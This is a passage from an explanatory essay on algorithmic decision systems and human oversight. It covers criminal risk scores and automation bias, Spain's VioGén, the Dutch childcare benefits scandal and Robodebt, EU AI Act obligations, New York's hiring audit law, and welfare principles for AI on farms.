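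### How a score changes the person who reads it

Courtroom records rarely show what a judge would have thought without the score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, could measure this with 554 members of the public, who estimated the risk posed by real past defendants. A random half saw a risk score as well as the defendant's details. The researchers measured the score's influence as

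I = (t − c)/(r − c),

where r is the score, c is the average estimate by people who did not see it, and t is the average by people who did. If the score is 50%, people without it estimate 30% and people with it estimate 40%, its influence is 0.5.

Scores that were higher than participants' own estimates had 25.9% more influence when the defendant was Black. For example, if a score raised the estimate for a White defendant from 30% to 40%, it would raise the estimate for a comparable Black defendant from 30% to about 42.6%. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants. Their predictions were less accurate than the score they were shown, and more confident participants tended to do worse.

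*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment with 2,140 people that separated their estimates of risk from their decisions about it. Seeing a risk score made people's estimates more accurate, but it also made them weigh risk more heavily against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. This shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% and reduced the aid participants gave in decisions about government home-improvement loans by 8.3%. A reviewer who is meant to consider values that the algorithm's objective leaves out may therefore adopt that objective instead. However, the participants were members of the public making simulated decisions, and judges' training and habits may protect them from this effect.

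### Police who keep the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into a system called VioGén, which produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels, and may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her home at the highest.

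Officers can change the score, but *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas, the algorithm-auditing organisation behind the report, concludes that the software is effectively making the decision. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The article also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

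The 95% figure does not by itself prove that officers defer too much, because careful officers would also keep the score about that often if it were right 95% of the time. A researcher would need to know how officers would have rated the same women without the score, as in the randomised trial of bail scores in Wisconsin. Spain's interior ministry has seldom given academics access to the data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, and Eticas (2024) says that its offer of a free internal audit did not lead to one. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the system (The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025)).

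Blame is probably one reason Spanish police keep nearly every score while American judges reject so many. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) note that a recommendation can act as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it, even if it tells the decision-maker nothing new. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending if released. Jailing him carries a penalty of 1 in regret, whatever he would have done. If she releases him and he reoffends, the penalty is 10 in public criticism, or 4 if an algorithm recommended release. Without the algorithm, release has an expected penalty of 2, so she jails him. If the algorithm recommends release, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, so she releases him, although her estimate of his risk is the same.

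Real judges seem to respond to this kind of protection from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and suggests that such recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. For a Spanish police officer, keeping a score is the safest choice, because she takes the blame if she lowers it and the man attacks again, while raising it commits police time that her station may not have.

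Blame cannot be the whole explanation, because judges in the city Angelova studied released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining. Judges also have a long tradition of independence, and under the law there, they were supposed to release most defendants. Police officers work in a hierarchy, and VioGén's score is tied directly to a set of protective measures, so changing the score may feel like breaking procedure. No study has compared these explanations directly.

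Automation bias probably contributes when the reviewer feels less expert than the machine or has little time. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a human to supervise them. Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the policies assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct for its biases, though the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. He also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than admitting there is none, because it lets an agency adopt a system it could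 not otherwise defend. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can then blame the employee who approved the decision.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm to inform and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the proposal. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes the related point that human control may leave the people affected worse off unless organisations keep testing whether it is effective.

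In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue for human review. They accept that reviewers may trust a system too much or lack time and knowledge, but argue that reviewers can still catch some errors, that people, unlike software, can bear responsibility, and that a person can respond to circumstances with empathy. A teacher who asks why a pupil keeps failing may learn that the pupil is looking after his younger siblings, and give him more time.

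The third argument is the hardest for Green to answer. Under his approval process, officials would judge a system by how it treats people in general, but none could have known in advance that Omega Young, the woman in Indiana who lost her Medicaid, would miss an appointment because she was in hospital. Only someone dealing with her case could have made an exception. Judges in Virginia also kept many young people out of jail by ignoring a score in which youth counted only as a danger.

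The argument from responsibility is weaker. A named reviewer is useful to a victim only if the reviewer had real power over the decision. An adviser in a Polish job centre whose manager forbade changes would have taken the blame for somebody else's choice. Green's conclusion therefore seems right where an agency offers human review as a remedy for a flaw it already knows about, such as a biased proxy, when it should fix the proxy instead. His argument does not show that a sound system would be better without a reviewer.

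### Do explanations and training help?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend guidelines on when to override, a way for reviewers to justify their overrides, and data that show reviewers their own performance and biases. Interview participants had also asked for clearer guidance. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. It varied only whether the professionals had an AI and which kind. The results show that explanations were not enough to make reviewers reject unfair advice, but they can't show whether explanations helped at all, because everyone with an AI saw an explanation of its grades.

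Explanations can make a reviewer's decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when software recommended the wrong treatment and gave an easily understood explanation. A plausible reason for a bad recommendation may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked the recommendation.

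Angelova and colleagues suggest training weaker judges to focus on the factors that the best judges use, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. Nobody has shown that judges trained this way would interpret those factors as well as the best judges do. Letting only the best 10% override the algorithm would require identifying them reliably. The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were, but even with nearly 38,000 cases, their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

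Organisations could at least measure the problem by having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. They could then count how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing it, and check which of those changes were improvements. The Spanish police could find out whether officers keep 95% of scores because they agree with them. The extra step would take time, and some reviewers might refuse to reconsider their first answer, so an agency should try it on a random share of cases first.

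### A reviewer who shares the system's goal

The EDPS lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer who shares the system's goal will correct only the mistakes that keep the system from reaching it. If an insurer's software overcharges customers and the reviewer's job is to protect the insurer's profits, she has no reason to see the overcharging as a problem.

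Farms are an extreme case. In the invented barn with 1,000 lame birds, the farmer set the alarm to its strict level, which flagged 300 of them along with 95 healthy birds. Suppose a skilled manager checks every alert and dismisses the 95 false alarms. This saves the farm 95 in treatment costs and raises the net gain from 205 to 300. All of her overrides are correct, and an auditor who counted them would consider her conscientious. But her review doesn't help the 700 lame birds that the alarm didn't flag. Treating one would gain the farm only 1, so she has no financial reason to look for them if finding each bird costs more than that.

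A payment for each lame bird would give the reviewer a reason to intervene, as it did for the farmer choosing between alarm settings. The farm could also bring in a vet whose income does not depend on the farm's profit.

Paying her would not help if she did not think the harm was wrong. A manager who has worked with fast-growing chickens for twenty years may consider some lameness normal. She could be honest, independent and kind to animals by the standards of her trade, and still approve a stocking plan that gives every bird too little room to move. A vet with the same training might agree with her. Such a reviewer needs a standard from outside the industry, such as a maximum share of lame birds above which the farm must change its breed or stocking density, whatever that costs.

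A hen cannot dispute a decision or tell the reviewer what the cameras have missed, so a standard like this also has to make up for some of the information that victims can provide elsewhere. A defendant can tell the judge that he missed court because he was in hospital, and a woman in Spain can tell the police that a low score is wrong, although Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their score.

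## Can laws, courts and audits prevent the harm?

Unlike hens, which have no legal remedy, welfare claimants in the Netherlands and Australia had courts, ombudsmen and a free press. Even so, two government schemes to recover benefit payments harmed claimants for years before anyone stopped it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit and reclaims whatever it thinks a family should not have received. O'Sullivan says its fraud detection system had one narrow objective, to recover as much money as possible, with no matching instruction to protect due process. The state gained from correct accusations but bore none of the harm from wrong ones, which fell entirely on the families.

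Between 2004 and 2019 the office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a tiny mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many of those families would have stayed together without the debts.

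The number of victims is in dispute. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward (Dutch News (2024)), and the government eventually compensated 44,000. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC's sources believe at least 20,000 of those were not victims, which would leave at most 24,000 who were. The government had accepted parents' word that they never received a letter warning them that payments would stop, although officials said the letters were on record. The finance ministry says nobody can know the number without reassessing every file.

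Officials had early warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families, and a lawyer inside the tax office advised it to compensate parents, but it did not follow her advice. Journalists at the broadcaster RTL exposed the affair in 2018. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld full repayment for years and only began to consider whether repayments were proportionate in 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found fault with ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges (Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). The government resigned the following month.

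Software explains part of this. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications from 2013 onwards and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring cases without learning why the model had picked them. The model therefore discriminated in helping to decide whom the office investigated. But the office had been stopping benefits for about nine years before it had the model. A perfectly fair model would have spread the debts more evenly but not reduced them, because their size depended on how officials and judges interpreted the law. Under that interpretation, a parent who received €12,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share owed the whole €12,000.

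The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, concluded that the failings were systemic and involved every branch of government, but that the rule of law eventually worked (Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021)). A family that lost its benefit in 2005 waited 14 years for that. In January 2025 a committee warned that compensating everyone fully could take another 15 to 20 years, according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025).

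### Robodebt

Australia's government wanted to save more than a billion Australian dollars by recovering overpaid benefits. Its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She correctly reports no income while she is claiming. The software averages her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 a fortnight, and calculates that she should have received only $375 a fortnight in benefits. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $2,275, none of which she owes. To contest it, she may have to find payslips from several years earlier.

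The government raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021. It collected about A$751 million of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. From March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily rely on his rulings.

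Robodebt ended after Deanna Amato, a recipient backed by a legal aid organisation, took the government to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. The concession came about three years after the full launch and nearly five years after the first legal warning.

Staff had sometimes made the mistake of averaging incomes before the system was automated. Automation spread that mistake by raising the number of checks roughly fiftyfold, from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Officials and ministers chose to make claimants disprove their debts, and to continue the scheme after lawyers had doubted it.

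The two scandals call for different remedies. Dutch parents could go to court, but the judges applied the rule that was ruining them. Although Australian law supported the claimants' case, the government avoided a ruling that would have established this for everyone. Better access to courts would have helped the Australian claimants much sooner than the Dutch parents, who needed a different rule.

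### Challenging a score in court

The Dutch government also used a system called SyRI, which combined data from different agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated European privacy rules (NL Times, 2023). The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But they objected that the government would not reveal the risk model, so nobody could check whether SyRI discriminated against the poor neighbourhoods where the agencies had used it.

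In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score whose calculation was secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation that Northpointe kept secret, and that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court upheld his sentence, but ruled that a score may not determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's secrecy, its reliance on group data and doubts about its treatment of minorities.

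Those warnings probably do little. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI despite a warning. The *Loomis* ruling also makes it hard to prove that a score changed a sentence, because a judge can say, as the trial judge did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

Pasco County's residents had more success. Their lawsuit challenged what deputies did, such as repeated visits to their homes, so they did not have to show that a formula was wrong. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights and paid $105,000.

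### Cities that banned predictive policing

Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's earliest customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. New Orleans followed in December and Oakland in January 2021. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on their budget. A police force that drops software to save money can buy it again later, but one under a ban needs its city council to change the law first.

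A ban on predictive policing software does not change how police patrol without it. If analysts go back to maps based on a year or more of crime records, the simulation of Baltimore suggests that the racial gap could be wider than with PredPol.

The Dutch police began phasing out a similar tool nationally on 1 December 2025 after an evaluation, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The tool, in use since 2015, divided areas into squares 125 metres wide and estimated the risk in each from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. The entry lists the system's reliance on citizens' reports as a disadvantage. The count of suspects may have been a bigger disadvantage, because it depends partly on whom the police have already investigated.

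### The EU's ban on predicting a person's crimes

The European Union's AI Act would not have forced the police to drop CAS. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that rely *solely* on profiling or assessing personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Commission's guidelines give the example of police who make such a prediction using only a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

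The ban reflects the principle that the authorities should judge people by what they have done. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains where it stops:

- It does not cover predictions about places, unless the system also profiles individuals.
- It does not cover a system that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.
- It does not cover administrative offences, or systems used exclusively for national security.

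A private company can fall under the ban if it acts for the police or if the law requires it to screen people, as when a bank checks customers for money laundering.

The word "solely" matters most, because a police force can keep a system if it adds other information, although the guidelines say that this must be real, substantial and meaningful. The exception for human assessment also depends on someone actually making one. VioGén probably qualifies as support for such an assessment because Spanish police ask about reported violence, but officers leave 95% of its scores unchanged. A regulator would have to watch officers work to find out whether they assess the risk themselves.

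The exemption for places is also controversial. The civil liberties group Statewatch argues that location-based systems lead to racial and economic profiling just as individual ones do. It is unclear whether the ban would have prevented either benefits scandal. The Dutch model may have fallen outside the ban because much benefit enforcement is administrative. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Robodebt's division by 26 hardly involves inference, so it may not have counted as AI.

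### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act permits other systems that could seriously affect people but classes them as *high-risk*. These include many tools for policing, courts, hiring, credit and public benefits. Their makers will have to assess risks, check training data for bias, keep records and design their systems for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

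| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for policing, hiring, credit or benefits | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

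Systems already in use get more time. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private company's hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling the same model. This could discourage improvement, because a company that replaced a biased proxy might have to meet every high-risk duty while competitors with unchanged tools remained exempt.

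The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this second check for the police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate.

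None of this requires evidence that reviewers improve decisions, which Ben Green wanted agencies to provide. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act says too little about how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should continue. The 2026 changes also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers must still take steps to help staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

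The Act does not specify which measure of fairness a system must meet. Meding expects technical standards to clarify this, and warns of "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever measure makes its system look fair. Amsterdam's conflicting results would have allowed this.

One change in July makes testing easier by letting organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when no other data would do. They must not pass the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor still has to ask the organisation to run the tests, as Lighthouse Reports did.

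### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If software passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law does not set a minimum.

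In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

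The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

Relying on complaints was bound to work badly here, because an applicant who receives no notice does not know that software rejected her. The employers that break the law most completely are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. The audits also cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so they would not have helped Kyle Behm, whose personality test raised a question of disability.

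The law's defenders can reply that it is a first attempt, and that the published reports contain figures employers never had to reveal before. A city could improve the law by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. A false declaration would then be a violation that inspectors could prove.

### Who notices a pattern?

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias and stopped it after a pilot, without waiting for a complaint. The other welfare systems harmed claimants before they were stopped. Each claimant saw only her own debt, which could have been an isolated error. Someone who could compare many cases, such as the Dutch ombudsman, could see much more easily that the policy was at fault.

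Regulators can also look for errors that no individual would report. Dutch probation services used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. In February 2026 the country's justice inspectorate found that someone had swapped two of its formulas, so it misjudged the risk of reoffending in about a quarter of cases, or roughly 11,000 a year (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services*, 2026). It often underestimated the risk for drug users and people with serious mental illness (NL Times, *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). Defendants were unlikely to report the error, because those scored too low had no reason to complain and those scored too high had no way of knowing about the swapped formulas. The ministry told the probation service to fix OxRec or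 stop using it.

The inspectorate exposed the error only after years of use, but it did not need a victim to come forward. Neither did the SyRI case, because organisations could sue on the public's behalf. The AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a regulator. Loomis, by contrast, could challenge only his own sentence.

### What the law limits on farms

Animals depend on people to complain for them, so rules that inspectors can enforce by measuring a barn are especially valuable to them. For example, the EU's 2007 directive on meat chickens sets a limit of 33 kg of bird per square metre, or about 14 birds of 2.3 kg. Farms that meet extra conditions on ventilation and records may keep up to 39 kg. Those with good inspection results and low death rates in at least seven consecutive flocks may keep up to 42 kg, or about 18 birds.

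The EU banned bare cages for laying hens in 2012 but still allows larger ones with perches and nests. After a petition with about 1.4 million signatures, the Commission promised in 2021 to propose phasing out cages by the end of 2023. It missed that date and later aimed for the end of 2026. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch blame the lack of progress on aggressive industry lobbying. Even a prompt proposal would need approval from the European Parliament and national governments, and farmers would then need years to adapt.

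The United States has no federal limit on stocking density. Some states have acted on their own, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs born to closely confined sows, even if the farm is in another state. California also requires cage-free eggs, but its law does not cover chickens raised for meat.

Much of what the public knows about these farms comes from people who took jobs there and filmed in secret. Several American states have made this a crime under what critics call "ag-gag" laws. Federal courts struck down Utah's law and much of Idaho's as violations of free speech. But in 2024 an appeals court upheld two Iowa laws, one against getting a farm job by deception in order to cause harm and one against placing cameras while trespassing. Under such laws, people can be punished for exposing cruelty, even though crowding the animals is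 often legal.

AI law adds almost no protection for animals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to non-human welfare, but that reference applies only to developers of the most powerful models, so it doesn't cover a camera that detects lameness in a barn. The AI Act's high-risk duties aim to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's revised definition of a safety component refers to danger to "persons or property", so chickens could count only as their owner's property.

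### Four principles for farm AI

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think a complete ban on AI in farming would be unworkable, because ordinary farm computers will gradually acquire AI features and no legal definition would separate them from AI. They also distrust broad ethical statements, such as a 2019 proposal by an EU working group that AI should take "other living beings" into account, which forbids nothing in particular. They instead suggest four principles that are more specific.

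Their first principle is that companies must not use AI as a reason to raise stocking densities, and that AI must not drive a shift towards cages. An inspector cannot easily prove why a farmer added birds, but she can enforce a fixed cap whatever the reason. The EU's sliding limit works against the principle because it allows higher densities on farms with low mortality. A flock slaughtered at 35 days counts as having low mortality if fewer than 3.1% of the birds die. If monitoring cuts a farm's death rate from 4% to 3%, the farm may eventually qualify to move from 39 to 42 kg per square metre, nearly 8% more chicken in the same barn. To follow the principle, the EU would have to stop allowing higher densities in return for low mortality. The shift towards cages is harder to prevent because it results from many companies' decisions, so only a ban or a limit on cages would address it.

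Under the second principle, companies would have to publish which welfare problems their systems detect, how many cases they find, and what they do about them. A regulator could require this, but New York's experience suggests that many companies would publish nothing unless someone checked. The numbers could also mislead. In the invented barn with 1,000 lame birds, the strict setting produced 395 alerts and the sensitive one 2,800. A shopper who compared the two figures would prefer the farm with fewer alerts, even though it left more lame birds untreated, so companies would also need to publish their detection rates.

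The third principle makes companies accountable for problems that their systems detect but nobody treats. It also forbids them from lowering a detector's sensitivity to reduce false alarms. Taken literally, this ban would rule out sensible adjustments, because every detector has to ignore some weak signals. A minimum detection rate would be easier to enforce. For example, if a vet examined 1,000 birds at random in that barn, she would find about 50 lame ones. The strict setting would have flagged around 15 of them and the sensitive one around 45, a difference too large to be due to chance.

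Such a rule could still backfire, because a farm that is liable only for the problems its system detects can avoid liability by not buying a system. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to lameness however the farm finds it, or require monitoring on every large farm. The second option would be premature while so many products remain untested, a concern that the Scottish research group SEFARI (2025) shares.

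The last principle is that farmers should keep making the decisions they make now. It protects them from companies that would set the temperature or feed from a distant office. Courts could enforce it through the contracts between farmers and companies. But it would preserve the existing division of power, and American chicken companies already choose their growers' birds and feed. It also does little where there was never a farmer to protect. The British company Better Origin sells a shipping container in which AI feeds, manages and kills insects, and the buyer needs no experience with animals.

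A farmer's independence does not necessarily help the animals either. The farmer in the invented barn had full control over her alarm and chose the strict setting because it paid better. The third principle would take that choice away from her, so a law based on all four would have to state that welfare limits take priority over the farmer's independence.
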